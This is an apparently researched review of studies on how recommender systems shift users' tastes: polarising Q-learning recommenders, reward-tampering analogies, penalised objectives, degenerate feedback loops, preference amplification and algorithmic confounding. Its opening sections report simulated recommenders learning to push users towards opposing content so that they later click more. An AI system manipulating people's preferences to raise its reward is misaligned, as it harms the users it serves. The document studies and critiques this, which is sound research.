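In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the probability that she will click on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while centrists never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They stress that the rule greatly simplifies the real phenomenon.

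The recommender's input is six counts, the number of articles shown and the number of clicks for each of three sources. It receives a reward of 1 per click, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, and trains by Q-learning. Many researchers now combine Q-learning with deep neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans used the plain version because it is proven to converge towards the best policy. A deep network might have settled on a harmless policy only because it failed to find one with a higher reward.

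The researchers then ran the trained policy 10,000 times on each type of user. With left-wing users, the policy spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, although these users clicked on only about one in ten of them. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The policy went through the same phases with four other types of user it had not been trained on.

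The centrists serve as a control. The recommender could not change their tastes, and it gave them what they already preferred. This makes it hard to explain the right-wing articles in the second quarter as a way to gather information, because the recommender had already identified the user's side.

The number of clicks the strategy gains depends on the polarisation factor, for which the paper gives no value. A recommender that knows it is facing a strong left user can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks if it shows only left-wing articles. If the factor were always 1.1, showing seven right-wing articles first would raise the user's probability of clicking a left-wing article to the 0.75 ceiling, and the session would yield 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks. If the factor were always 1.02, the same seven articles would raise that probability only to 0.46, and the total would be about 11.3 clicks.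 At that value, showing even one right-wing article would lower the expected total.

The gain in the experiment seems to have been modest. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained policy with a crude one that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck to whichever source had done best. The crude policy earned similar rewards. They see this as a further reason for concern, because training kept converging on the harmful policy even though a less harmful one would have done about as well. But the crude policy also polarises people by accident, because about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a recommender would earn if it left users' tastes alone.

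### Why fixes for reward tampering don't transfer

Recommenders that shift users' tastes pose a problem similar to reward tampering, in which a system alters the process that evaluates it instead of doing its task. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed several remedies for reward tampering, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that none offers a quick fix for recommenders.

In the reward-tampering problem, the system's actions cannot change the intended standard, but they can change the system's estimate of it. The danger is that the system will distort this estimate so that its own behaviour scores well. A recommender does not need to distort its reward, which is a fixed rule such as one point per click. It changes the user instead, who is part of the environment it acts on. Tampering with the user therefore changes the transition function, which determines which clicks follow which recommendations.

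Three of the remedies assume that the hidden standard does not affect what the system observes next. In recommendation, this would mean that a user's interests do not affect her recorded clicks. Without any evidence of success in its records, a system could not learn which recommendations work, so there would be no reason to use reinforcement learning.

A fourth remedy is more promising. The system would first build an explicit model of the user's tastes, and its reward would be the engagement that this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user. But people's tastes also change for other reasons. If a friend got someone interested in politics, the system would keep recommending according to the old model and serve her badly. A working version would need to know how her tastes would have developed without the recommender's influence.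 Kasirzadeh and Evans credit Carroll and colleagues with progress on this.

### Tastes on a circle

Carroll and colleagues represent each taste and each item as a point on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, which is 1 when the two coincide, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. A recommender can gain by moving users to a part of the circle where they choose less randomly, but not by strengthening their preferences, since all preferences have the same strength.

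In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a user chooses an item with probability proportional to its share of the feed multiplied by e^(βv), where v is the item's value to her and β measures how consistently she follows her tastes. β depends on the direction of her tastes, expressed as an angle, and peaks at 1 at 80 degrees and at 4 at 270 degrees. If all kinds of item are equally common, a user's choices have an average value of about 0.45 at the lower peak and about 0.86 at the higher one. The simulation therefore builds in Russell's mechanism, because more predictable users bring more engagement.

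Users start near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, so the region with the most engagement is about 140 degrees away. Their tastes move according to a rule adapted from an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own tastes. Each user predicts what future feeds will contain and tends to adopt tastes that those feeds would satisfy, but she overestimates whatever is most common now. The simulation models this by cubing each item's share of the feed, so a user whose feed is 60% sport and 40% music expects about 77% sport.

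Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender with γ = 0 and another with γ = 0.99, using the same algorithm for both. They scored the chosen items in three ways: by the user's tastes at the time, by her initial tastes, and by the tastes she would have had under random recommendations. The last of these is the natural preference shift. They also trained penalised versions of both recommenders, which brought the scores from 1,000 simulated sessions to these averages:

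| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. This is because an item's value depends on the angle between it and the user's tastes. An item that perfectly suits someone at 270 degrees is worth cos 140° = −0.77 to someone at 130 degrees. Under random recommendations, users drifted the other way, towards 80 degrees, and the same item is worth −0.98 to a user there.

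In this simulation, the myopic recommender, which had a short horizon, also pushed users towards 270 degrees, but much less strongly.

We can infer little about real recommenders from the size of these effects. Carroll and colleagues write that they chose a setting in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings have this property. They also gave the recommender running estimates of each user's initial tastes, current tastes and tastes under random recommendations. This sped up training and, they argue, does not change which policy is best. But it meant the recommender did not have to infer tastes from clicks, which could be the hardest part of the strategy in practice.

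### Estimating tastes from past choices

A company can't observe its users' tastes directly. It has only logs of what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose estimating from these logs how tastes change, then using the estimates to test a new recommender before deploying it.

The method assumes a choice rule, the formula that links tastes to choices. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over her tastes at the next step. That distribution is combined with the next feed and the choice rule to predict what she will pick. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the log. The log doesn't record anyone's tastes, but the network has to represent them well enough to predict the choices.

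The method forecasts how a new recommender would shift users' tastes by simulating the future one step at a time. At each step, it takes a feed from the new recommender, samples the user's choice from the network's prediction, and adds both to the history. It then averages the results of many simulations.

Estimating natural preference shifts requires a further step, because the users in the log have already used another recommender. A second network estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices. A third uses that estimate to predict what her preferences would be now if she had seen random recommendations from the beginning. According to Carroll and colleagues, the ideal comparison would be a person with access to all content and full control over how her tastes develop. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but whether they are the right baseline is open to dispute.

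Estimates of a user's tastes depend on the assumed choice rule. Suppose a user sees equal amounts of sport and music and picks sport four times out of five. Under the formula above, the odds of 4 to 1 equal e^(β × difference in value). If β is 1, sport is worth 1.39 more to her than music, but if β is 4, the difference is only 0.35. The same clicks can therefore reflect a strong preference followed loosely or a weak one followed closely. When Carroll and colleagues gave their network a somewhat wrong β, it still estimated tastes nearly as well as an exact calculation using the true rules for how tastes change. Larger errors in β made the estimates worse. The researchers suggest comparing choice rules by how well they predict held-out choices, which a company could do with real logs.

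The network trained on 7,500 simulated sessions of ten steps each. The data were favourable for its later task of predicting the effects of the random recommender, which always shows a uniform mix of content. Half the sessions came from a similar recommender that showed a uniform mix 80% of the time. The other half came from one that picked feeds at random, each made up mostly of one type of content. Commercial logs would probably contain far less of this variety, since platforms mostly show people what they are likely to click on.

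### Adding a penalty to the objective

The penalised recommenders try to keep engagement high while limiting the change in tastes. Write E for engagement under the user's tastes at the time, E₀ for the value of the same items under her initial tastes, and Eₙ for their value under her natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues measure the distance from each baseline as the difference in value, so the objective is

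E − a(E − E₀) − b(E − Eₙ)

where a and b set the strength of the two penalties. Collecting terms gives (1 − a − b)E + aE₀ + bEₙ. If a and b are both one third, all three terms have equal weight, which is how the experiments were set up. Item B is less attractive under this objective, because the extra clicks that follow a change of taste count for only a third of the total.

The summed score in the table, E + E₀ + Eₙ, is the quantity the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise. Its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 therefore shows that training achieved its stated goal, but it isn't independent evidence that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues regard the sum as a better stand-in for real value than engagement alone, though they present it as a hedge between imperfect measures.

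They also write that the penalty slightly lowered engagement, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is a loss a company would notice. That left it below the engagement of the ordinary myopic recommender.

The measure of distance can also be negative, which a distance should never be. For the penalised long-horizon recommender, the distance from initial tastes is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, which means users would have valued the items more with their initial tastes than with the ones they actually had. The objective can therefore reward a system for serving a person's past tastes at the expense of her present ones. Carroll and colleagues warn against systems that actively try to keep preferences static, which is partly why they include natural shifts as a second baseline.

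They also tested whether the method works when the company has only estimates of the user dynamics. They trained a penalised recommender entirely on simulated choices from the learned model, then scored it with the true user dynamics. Its summed score was 15.52, close to the 16.05 of the version trained directly on the "real" simulated users. In this environment, the learned model was therefore an adequate replacement for the true dynamics during training.

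The learned model worked less well as a warning system. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, it estimated the value of the chosen items at 1.28 under initial tastes and 2.05 under natural tastes, when the true figures were −0.08 and −1.09. It estimated the sum at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. The model still ranked this recommender well below the penalised one, which it estimated at 14.87, but that gap is large and easy to detect. Carroll and colleagues report estimated scores only for long-horizon recommenders, so it is unclear whether the model would have ranked the unpenalised one below the myopic recommender, whose true sum was 9.69.

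### Limits on influence and users who resist

A system penalised for shifting someone's tastes may still shift them a long way if the extra engagement is large enough. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes hard limits instead. It measures how far a person's expected preferences under the system are from those under a baseline policy, then caps both the total over a period and the shift in any single step. Without the per-step cap, even a small permitted total could be used up in one abrupt change. Where preferences are not observable, the proposal compares the choices people would make in one fixed situation. This could avoid the need for a choice rule, though Carroll and colleagues point out that measuring behaviour alone discards the underlying preferences.

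More realistic users might weaken the incentive to shift tastes, even if the objective stays the same. In the simulations above, nobody can leave; the political readers stay for all 30 articles, and the users on the circle have to choose something from every feed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) instead models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original opinions. Under some conditions, these users do better by adjusting how closely they follow recommendations than by using a fixed rule, even though they consume less content.

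*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) calculates where users' opinions settle in a related model, on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). A user who starts at x₀ and keeps using a platform at the same rate while it pulls her towards u₀ settles at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, where η is the weight of her original opinion. With x₀ = 0.2, u₀ = 1 and η = 0.75, she ends up at 0.4. If she gradually stops using the platform, she returns to 0.2. She can also set a limit on how far her opinion will drift and cut back enough to stay within it, while keeping some of the platform's benefit.

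These papers study what users should do, so they don't show how a long-horizon recommender would respond, but the two-item example gives some idea. With γ = 0.9, showing A forever is worth 6 clicks, and showing B is worth 0.4 + 7.2 = 7.6. If B also makes the user quit for good with probability q before the next step, its value falls to 0.4 + 7.2(1 − q), which is below 6 when q exceeds about 22%. A long-horizon learner would then do better with A, provided that users notice B's effect on them and are willing to leave because of it.

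## Repeated exposure that drives interests to extremes

A user's interests can become extreme even when nothing in the recommender's training rewards it for changing them. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind gave an early mathematical account of this in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They first asked how repeated exposure to an item changes a person's interest in it, regardless of who or what shows it. They then asked how much the recommender's choice of items speeds up or slows down that change.

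In the model, μₜ is the user's interest in an item after t exposures. It is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't, and it has no upper or lower limit. Each exposure shifts μ by an amount that can depend on chance and on her interest at the time. Items are independent, so seeing a football clip never changes her interest in tennis.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They define two versions, each of which has to hold with probability 1:

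- weak degeneracy, lim sup |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞: the interest passes every limit sooner or later, but it may come back in between
- strong degeneracy, lim |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞: the interest passes every limit and eventually stays beyond it

An interest that rises or falls by 0.01 on each toss of a fair coin is weakly but not strongly degenerate, because it eventually moves beyond any given distance from its starting point but also keeps returning there.

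The definitions allow unlimited interest, but they also apply to a scale with ends, where degeneracy means getting arbitrarily close to an end. In the simulations below, for example, the user clicks with probability φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click and an interest of 5 gives 99.3%.

### Compound growth

The simplest case leaves out chance and makes the next interest a linear function of the present one:

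μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

When b = 0, an interest that starts at 0.2 and grows by 10% per exposure reaches 0.2 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 23.5 after 50 exposures. If it shrinks by 10% per exposure, it falls to about 0.001.

When b isn't 0, the interest has a balance point at −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, the interest settles there however often the recommender shows the item. If k is positive, the interest moves exponentially away from the balance point, staying on the side where it started. With k = 0.1 and b = −0.02, for example, the balance point is 0.2. After 50 exposures, a user who started at 0.21 likes the item, with an interest of about 1.37, while a user who started at 0.19 dislikes it, with an interest of about −0.97.

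### The two theorems

Real interests are noisy, so Jiang and colleagues let each shift depend on chance. Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that the next exposure fails to raise an interest that stands at μ. The first theorem requires F to be continuous there and requires some level μ° for which

- F(μ, 0) < 1 for every μ ≥ μ°,
- F(μ, 0) > 0 for every μ ≤ μ°.

An interest above the level always has some chance of rising further, and an interest below it always has some chance of falling further, though these chances can be tiny. The theorem shows that such an interest is weakly degenerate.

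The proof uses the same reasoning that shows a long run of heads will eventually turn up in repeated coin tosses. For any limit B, there is a number n such that n outward steps in a row would carry the interest past the limit from anywhere between −B and B. Such a run has at least a fixed probability p > 0, so the chance that the interest stays within the limit through K successive batches of n steps is at most (1 − p)^K, which shrinks to 0 as K grows. Because this holds for every B, the interest eventually passes every limit with probability 1.

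The second theorem adds two conditions. No single shift may exceed some fixed size. And the average shift f̄(μ) must point outward at the extremes, so that for some ε > 0

- f̄(μ) > ε when μ is large enough,
- f̄(μ) < −ε when μ is negative enough.

The interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ and is strongly degenerate. On average, n exposures move it outward by at least εn, while random fluctuations around that average grow more slowly than n. Once the interest is far enough out, it therefore has a better than even chance of never coming back. If it does come back, by the first theorem it goes far out again, so it eventually leaves for good.

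### Five recommenders and one simulated user

Jiang and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows a user five of 100 items at each step. Her interest in an item rises by that item's step size, δ, if she clicks on it and falls by δ if she ignores it. The researchers drew starting interests at random between −1 and 1 and step sizes between −0.01 and 0.01. They averaged 30 runs of 5,000 steps for each of five recommenders, listed here from the fastest to the slowest at moving interests.

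| Recommender | The five items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | those with the largest δ, which it receives as data |
| Oracle | those with the highest current interest, which it receives as data |
| Thompson sampling | those with the highest values when it draws a plausible click rate for each item from the clicks so far |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | those with the highest observed click rate plus a bonus for items it has rarely shown |
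| Random | any five |

All the recommenders except the random one soon narrowed to about five items, which were also the user's strongest interests. Thompson sampling and UCB are the important cases for the second view because they narrowed her interests even though neither calculation counts changing the user as a benefit. Both treat click rates as fixed and look for the highest ones.

The random recommender moved her interests too, in both directions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that degeneration depends on the user's own dynamics, and that a recommender with a fixed set of items can only speed it up or slow it down. The difference in speed is still large. With these step sizes, their approximate formulas imply a long-run distance of about 0.021 per step for the optimal oracle and 0.003 for random choice, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in all 100 interests.

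Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate natural preference shift, but the interests of a user like this one drift towards extremes even under random recommendations. A penalty for departing from that baseline would therefore not prevent part of the degeneration.

### Items that a click makes less interesting

Jiang and colleagues write that, by the strong theorem, the interest in every simulated item goes to plus or minus infinity. This can't be right for the items with a negative δ, which make up about half of the 100. The average shift in the simulation is

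δφ(μ) − δ(1 − φ(μ)) = δ(2φ(μ) − 1)

The bracket is positive when the user likes the item and negative when she dislikes it. So if δ is positive, her interest moves away from 0 on average, and the strong theorem applies. If δ is negative, her interest moves back towards 0 on average. In that case, a user who likes the item clicks on it often, and each click lowers her interest, as with someone who has read enough about a subject.

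The weak theorem still covers these items, because a run of unlikely responses could move the interest any distance, but the wait would be extremely long. For δ = −0.01, the interest's long-run distribution under the printed rules is close to a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The interest would be beyond 1 or −1 in fewer than one exposure in 10²². At a thousand exposures a day, the wait would be more than 10¹⁶ years.

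Weak degeneracy is thus compatible with an interest that hardly changes in a lifetime, and almost any noisy interest on an unlimited scale has it. Strong degeneracy does describe an interest that keeps growing more extreme, but its theorem assumes that exposure pushes extreme interests further out on average, and a sceptic would want to see that effect measured. The main simulation result still holds despite the error, because the recommenders that follow the user's interests or clicks settle on items with a positive δ. Interest in the other items falls back, and they drop out of the top five.

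### Does the fastest change bring the most clicks?

According to Jiang and colleagues, the optimal oracle maximises both long-run engagement and the speed of degeneration. If so, the second view is connected to the first, because a long-horizon learner in their model would have an incentive to move interests as fast as possible, while a myopic learner would move them more slowly, as a side effect.

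Jiang and colleagues' rules support only part of this. The optimal oracle chooses items by δ, regardless of whether the user likes them. She starts with a negative interest in about half of the items it chooses, so she ignores those more often than she clicks on them, and each time she ignores one, her interest in it falls further. Jiang and colleagues do report that interests moved both up and down under this recommender. In the long run, the optimal oracle would get about 2.5 clicks per step on average, while the plain oracle, which shows items she likes, would get nearly five.

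A policy built for clicks would pick items that she already likes and that she quickly comes to like more. It would gain from strengthening her interests, as the first view predicts, but once an interest reaches 5, further growth can add less than one click per hundred exposures.

### Noise and new items

Jiang and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the oracle's scores sped up degeneration, even though it made the scores less accurate. Without noise, the oracle can keep recommending the same items. An item with a starting interest of 0.95 and a δ of 0.001 stays in the top five almost indefinitely, while one that starts at 0.3 with a δ of 0.01 never appears. With a little noise, the second item is occasionally shown, and the user's interest in it grows until it reaches the top even without the noise. With more noise, the choices become nearly random, and degeneration slows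 again.

A larger fixed set of items sped up both oracles, which had more fast-growing items to find, and slowed the other three. UCB has to show every item once before it can concentrate on any, which takes 2,000 steps with 10,000 items.

Jiang and colleagues recommend continual random exploration with a steady supply of new items as a remedy. They let the pool of items grow as 100 + 5t^η and ran each recommender for 10,000 steps. The third column of the table shows the expected number of times random choice would display one of the original items.

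| Growth of the pool | Final size | Showings per original item | Recommenders that stopped degenerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (η = 0) | 100 | 500 | none |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 600 | about 128 | random, UCB |
| Linear (η = 1) | 50,100 | about 6 | random, UCB, Thompson sampling |

Neither oracle stopped at any rate of growth, since both can keep returning to the same few items.

"Stopped" overstates the result in the middle row, since UCB's curve was still rising at the end. Jiang and colleagues also argue that when the pool grows more slowly than linearly with time, at least one item must be shown infinitely often. Strictly, that holds only for a fixed pool, since a recommender could keep retiring old items. But the average number of showings per item still rises without limit, so no fixed cap on showings could hold. Even with linear growth, random choice would keep showing the original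 items forever, though only about 11 times each in the first million steps. A guarantee therefore needs a cap on how often the recommender may show each item. Linear growth makes such a cap possible because there is always something new to show instead.

The remedy also depends on items being independent. Platforms constantly gain new videos, but new subjects appear much more slowly. If a person's interest is in the subject, a new video about the same conspiracy theory is another exposure to the old item.

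### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook made a similar objection in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021). Recommenders use a user's reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar items, and a model that treats items as independent leaves this out. The team also wanted a recommender with a definite rule for choosing items, whereas Jiang and colleagues simply assumed in their theorems that an item keeps appearing.

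The system uses matrix factorisation, which represents the user as a list of numbers u and each item as a list x. An item's score s is the sum of the products of matching entries in u and x, and the system predicts that the user will like the item with probability φ(s). It picks items to show at random, favouring those with higher scores, and after each response it adjusts u to reduce its prediction error.

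The assumption about the user is that she is always slightly ahead of the prediction. Her true probability of liking an item is

φ(s) + γ · α · r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is her sensitivity and α is the distance from φ(s) to the nearer end of the scale, 0 or 1. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.7, the system predicts 67% and the truth is 83%. With a score of −0.7, it predicts 33% and the truth is 17%.

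So the system raises its score, which had underestimated her interest, but her interest then exceeds the new score too. Kalimeris and colleagues write the average update as uₜ₊₁ = (I + Mₜ)uₜ, where I leaves u unchanged and Mₜ adds a change that always lengthens it. They prove that, if the items vary in every direction that u can represent, u stays fixed only if it starts at 0, which represents a user with no tastes. Otherwise, u gets longer at every step. If the items' features are also uncorrelated and on a common scale, every non-zero score moves further from 0 and keeps its sign.

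In simulations with synthetic items and with real film and song ratings, the predicted probability that a user would like an item moved towards 0 or 1. The system came to recommend mostly items similar to those it had favoured at the start.

The growth at each step can be too small to notice. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 3, the system already predicts a 95% chance of a like, and the user's actual chance is only 0.002 percentage points higher. By then her tastes are strong but have practically stopped changing.

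The user in this model also has no tastes apart from the system's estimate, u, so she would follow u even if it started out wrong. This assumption makes the proof possible. As one of their proposed remedies, Kalimeris and colleagues slowed the updates of u over time, which reduced both the amplification and the narrowing in simulation. The remedy was bound to work well there because the user's tastes change only when u changes.

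Removing unwanted content was less effective. The researchers simulated users inclined towards a rare type of item and cut its share of the catalogue from 1% to as little as 0.1%. The chance of seeing it still kept rising, because liking ordinary items with similar features moved u towards the rare ones.

They tested a personalised limit on Facebook itself. They identified people for whom videos with borderline nudity made up an average of more than 25% of viewing over a week, and multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for the treated group. Over three weeks, with 37,000 people in each group, treated users saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that the limit did not reduce engagement, but weak evidence of preference amplification, because people who had never wanted so many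 of these videos would have responded in the same way.

### Tastes that have somewhere to stop

Later models mostly keep tastes within bounds, so the question is where they settle. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), a user's tastes can change direction but not strength. If the system shows one item forever, her taste converges to that item if she liked it even slightly at first, and to its exact opposite if she disliked it. A system can then get high ratings very easily by repeating anything she mildly likes, without finding her favourite or planning ahead.

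In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) reach a different result for random recommendations. In their model, a user's tastes move towards whatever she sees, whether she likes it or not, by steps that shrink over time. The recommender is designed as if her tastes were fixed, and it shows item k with probability proportional to e^(a·sₖ), where sₖ is the item's estimated score and a sets how strongly high scores are favoured. When a = 0, the choice is random and every user's tastes end up at the average of the catalogue, whatever they were at the start. When a is very large, the system settles on one item and she comes to prefer it.

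A threshold separates these cases. Lankireddy and colleagues prove that only one resting point is possible if a < 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ measures how far the items' features can stretch a vector. Suppose the catalogue holds one sport item and one music item with unrelated features, so that ‖W‖ = 1 and the threshold is 2. At a = 1, all users end up evenly split. At a = 3, an even split is still a resting point, but any slight lean grows until a user is at 93% sport or 93% music. This contradicts their statement that all resting points are stable. At either 93% point, the system's estimate matches the user's tastes exactly.

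Random content therefore protects this user, although it failed to protect the one in Jiang and colleagues' model. De Pasquale and colleagues use a similar model to calculate how much engagement is lost through this protection. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1 and moves part of the way towards each recommendation. The system shows her content at 1 if x is above 0.5 and content at 0 otherwise, which drives every user's opinion to 0 or 1. If the system replaces a share ε of recommendations with random ones, a user on the upper side settles around 1 − ε/2 on average, or 0.9 when ε is 20%. Her engagement, which they measure as opinion times recommendation, then falls from 1 to about 0.81. They describe randomisation as crude and suggest ranking items by relevance while giving each viewpoint a minimum share.

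A pull back towards a user's original tastes can keep her interests from running to extremes, even if the system recommends no random content. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a user's tastes as a weighted average of her original tastes and the content she has consumed. It proves that, for a given recommendation policy, her tastes converge exponentially fast to a single point.

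Planning ahead does not guarantee stability either. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) treats recommendations as the controls in an optimisation problem where users also influence each other. The problem is well behaved while a positivity condition holds. When the condition fails, recommendations that are optimal by the designer's measure may leave opinions unstable, or there may be no optimal recommendation, only a series of ever better ones. The condition fails, for example, if the quantity being minimised subtracts engagement, measured as opinion times recommendation, because that quantity keeps falling as opinion and recommendation grow together.

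Exploration can backfire when the people who make the content respond to their audience. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models users who move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, and creators who do the same with the users who see their work. If every creator has at least some fixed chance of reaching every user, and neither side changes too quickly, then from almost any starting point everyone ends up in one cluster or in two opposite ones. The proof resembles that of the first theorem of Jiang and colleagues, because some finite sequence of recommendations always leads to this outcome and will eventually occur. Unlike the outcome in that theorem, these clusters are permanent.

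Showing each user only her k most relevant creators can prevent this, because it cuts the links that pull separate groups together. With n creators, the system can then keep n/k clusters (rounded down) indefinitely, so 30 creators and k = 5 allow six clusters. Experiments by Lin and colleagues on synthetic data and film ratings supported this. Their theorem guarantees polarisation but gives no rate, so polarisation could take far longer than any platform will last.

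## Retraining on the system's own data makes users' choices more alike

Users' choices can narrow even if their interests don't change, because the recommender learns from choices that its earlier recommendations influenced. Suppose a music service shows song A to 900 of its 1,000 listeners and song B to the other 100, and half of each group plays the song it was shown. The log then holds 450 plays of A and 50 of B. A system that treats plays purely as a sign of preference will score A nine times as high as B and show it even more, although listeners like the two songs equally.

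Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, use the term algorithmic confounding for what happens when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations. A user's preferences affect both what she chooses now and, through her past choices, what the system recommends. The platform therefore can't tell from its log alone how much of a choice came from her and how much from the system.

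### A hundred users with fixed tastes

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Each item has a fixed utility for each user, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the item's attributes match her preferences. Before choosing, she knows only part of that utility, 98% on average. Ten new items appear at each step. Every user then picks one item she hasn't had before, the one with the highest value of

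n^(−0.8) × known utility

where n is the item's position in her list. Position matters a great deal here. The tenth item's utility shrinks to 0.16 of its value, so it must be worth about 6.3 times as much to her as the first item before she will choose it. Her ignorance matters much less. With the settings in the paper, the known share of utility varies by only about 0.3 percentage points from item to item, so she judges items almost as well as if she knew everything. Most of the gap between her tastes and her behaviour comes from the order of the list.

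Six recommenders supply that order:

| Recommender | How it ranks items |
|---|---|
| Popularity | by the number of users who have chosen them, with the same list for everyone |
| Content filtering | by how well their attributes match preferences it has learned from the user's choices |
| Matrix factorisation | by patterns in who has chosen what |
| Social filtering | by what the user's connections have chosen |
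| Random | in random order |
| Ideal | by the user's true utility, which no real platform could know |

Users' tastes can't change here, so no learner gains reward by changing them. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to do so is absent. The recommenders that learn do so only by fitting past choices.

### Overlap and the ideal benchmark

Chaney and colleagues measure how alike two users' choices are with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two users each choose ten items and share four, they have 16 different items between them, and the index is 4/16 = 0.25. If they share six, the index rises to 6/14 ≈ 0.43.

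Users with similar tastes should have some overlap. A system that gave two jazz fans no albums in common would serve at least one of them poorly. Chaney and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap that the same two users would have under the ideal recommender. If a pair scores 0.43 with popularity ranking and 0.25 with ideal recommendations, the excess is 0.18. They attribute such an excess to the system relying on its picture of users more than their preferences justify. On this account, the same fault can push everyone towards majority tastes or confine a small group to its niche.

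The main test pairs each user with the person who looks most similar to them in the recommender's own model. Another test pairs users at random.

### Training once and training at every step

The simulations compare two schedules. In the first, users see new items in random order for 50 start-up steps, then the recommender trains once and the simulation runs for 50 more steps. In the second, the start-up lasts ten steps, and the recommender retrains on all the data so far at each of the remaining 90 steps. Chaney and colleagues averaged the results over ten random seeds.

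After a single training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back to it. With retraining at every step, the excess kept growing for every recommender except the random one, without a matching gain in utility. Among randomly paired users, popularity ranking produced the most excess overlap, as expected, since it gives everyone the same list. Matrix factorisation and social filtering came next, at similar levels, and content filtering produced the least, though still more than the ideal recommender.

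The paper reports 1,000 intervals per run, but both schedules add up to 100 intervals. Each interval adds ten new items, so 1,000 is probably the number of items.

A larger problem is that the schedules differ in more than how often the systems retrain. The repeatedly retrained system initially learns from 1,000 choices instead of 5,000, and it then makes recommendations for 90 steps instead of 50. The system that trains once can recommend only the 500 items that existed when it trained. Since users never repeat an item, they move further down a list that gains no new items, which could be why their overlap declined. A cleaner test would start both systems at the same step and vary only how often they retrain.

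### Lower utility and concentrated consumption

Users who got less utility, relative to the ideal recommender, tended to have more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes fare worst because a simple model fits them badly and steers them toward choices that suit others. But the link between overlap and lost utility is a correlation across users. A badly fitting model could cause both, so making such a user's choices more distinctive wouldn't necessarily make them better for her.

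The simulation may also understate the losses, because its users value an item as much after nine similar ones as they would have if they had seen it first. Chaney and colleagues expect the effects to be larger for people who value variety.

Overlap between pairs doesn't show how consumption spreads across the catalogue. For that, Chaney and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when users choose all items equally often and approaches 1 when a single item in a large catalogue takes everything. If n items stand in order from least to most chosen, and cᵣ is the number of choices for the item in place r, then

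G = Σ (2r − n − 1)cᵣ / (n Σ cᵣ)

Suppose four users each choose two items from a catalogue of four. If two users choose A and B and the other two choose C and D, each item is chosen twice and G = 0. If all four choose A and B, the counts are 0, 0, 4 and 4, and G = (4 + 12)/(4 × 8) = 0.5. In both cases, every user makes the same choices as at least one other user, so the Jaccard index for the closest pairs is 1. In the simulations, matrix factorisation and content filtering likewise made users' choices alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption more.

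### What the replication reproduced

Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description, using their own open-source toolkit for such studies. They ran 400 trials for each recommender and schedule, and each trial lasted 100 steps and ended with 1,000 items. They found the same general pattern, with much greater excess overlap under repeated training than after a single training. After a single training, excess overlap usually rose, then fell or grew more slowly. The random recommender stayed close to the ideal one.

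Their curves didn't match the originals exactly and covered only users paired by the recommender's own model. So no replication has been reported for the findings on random pairs, utility or the Gini coefficient.

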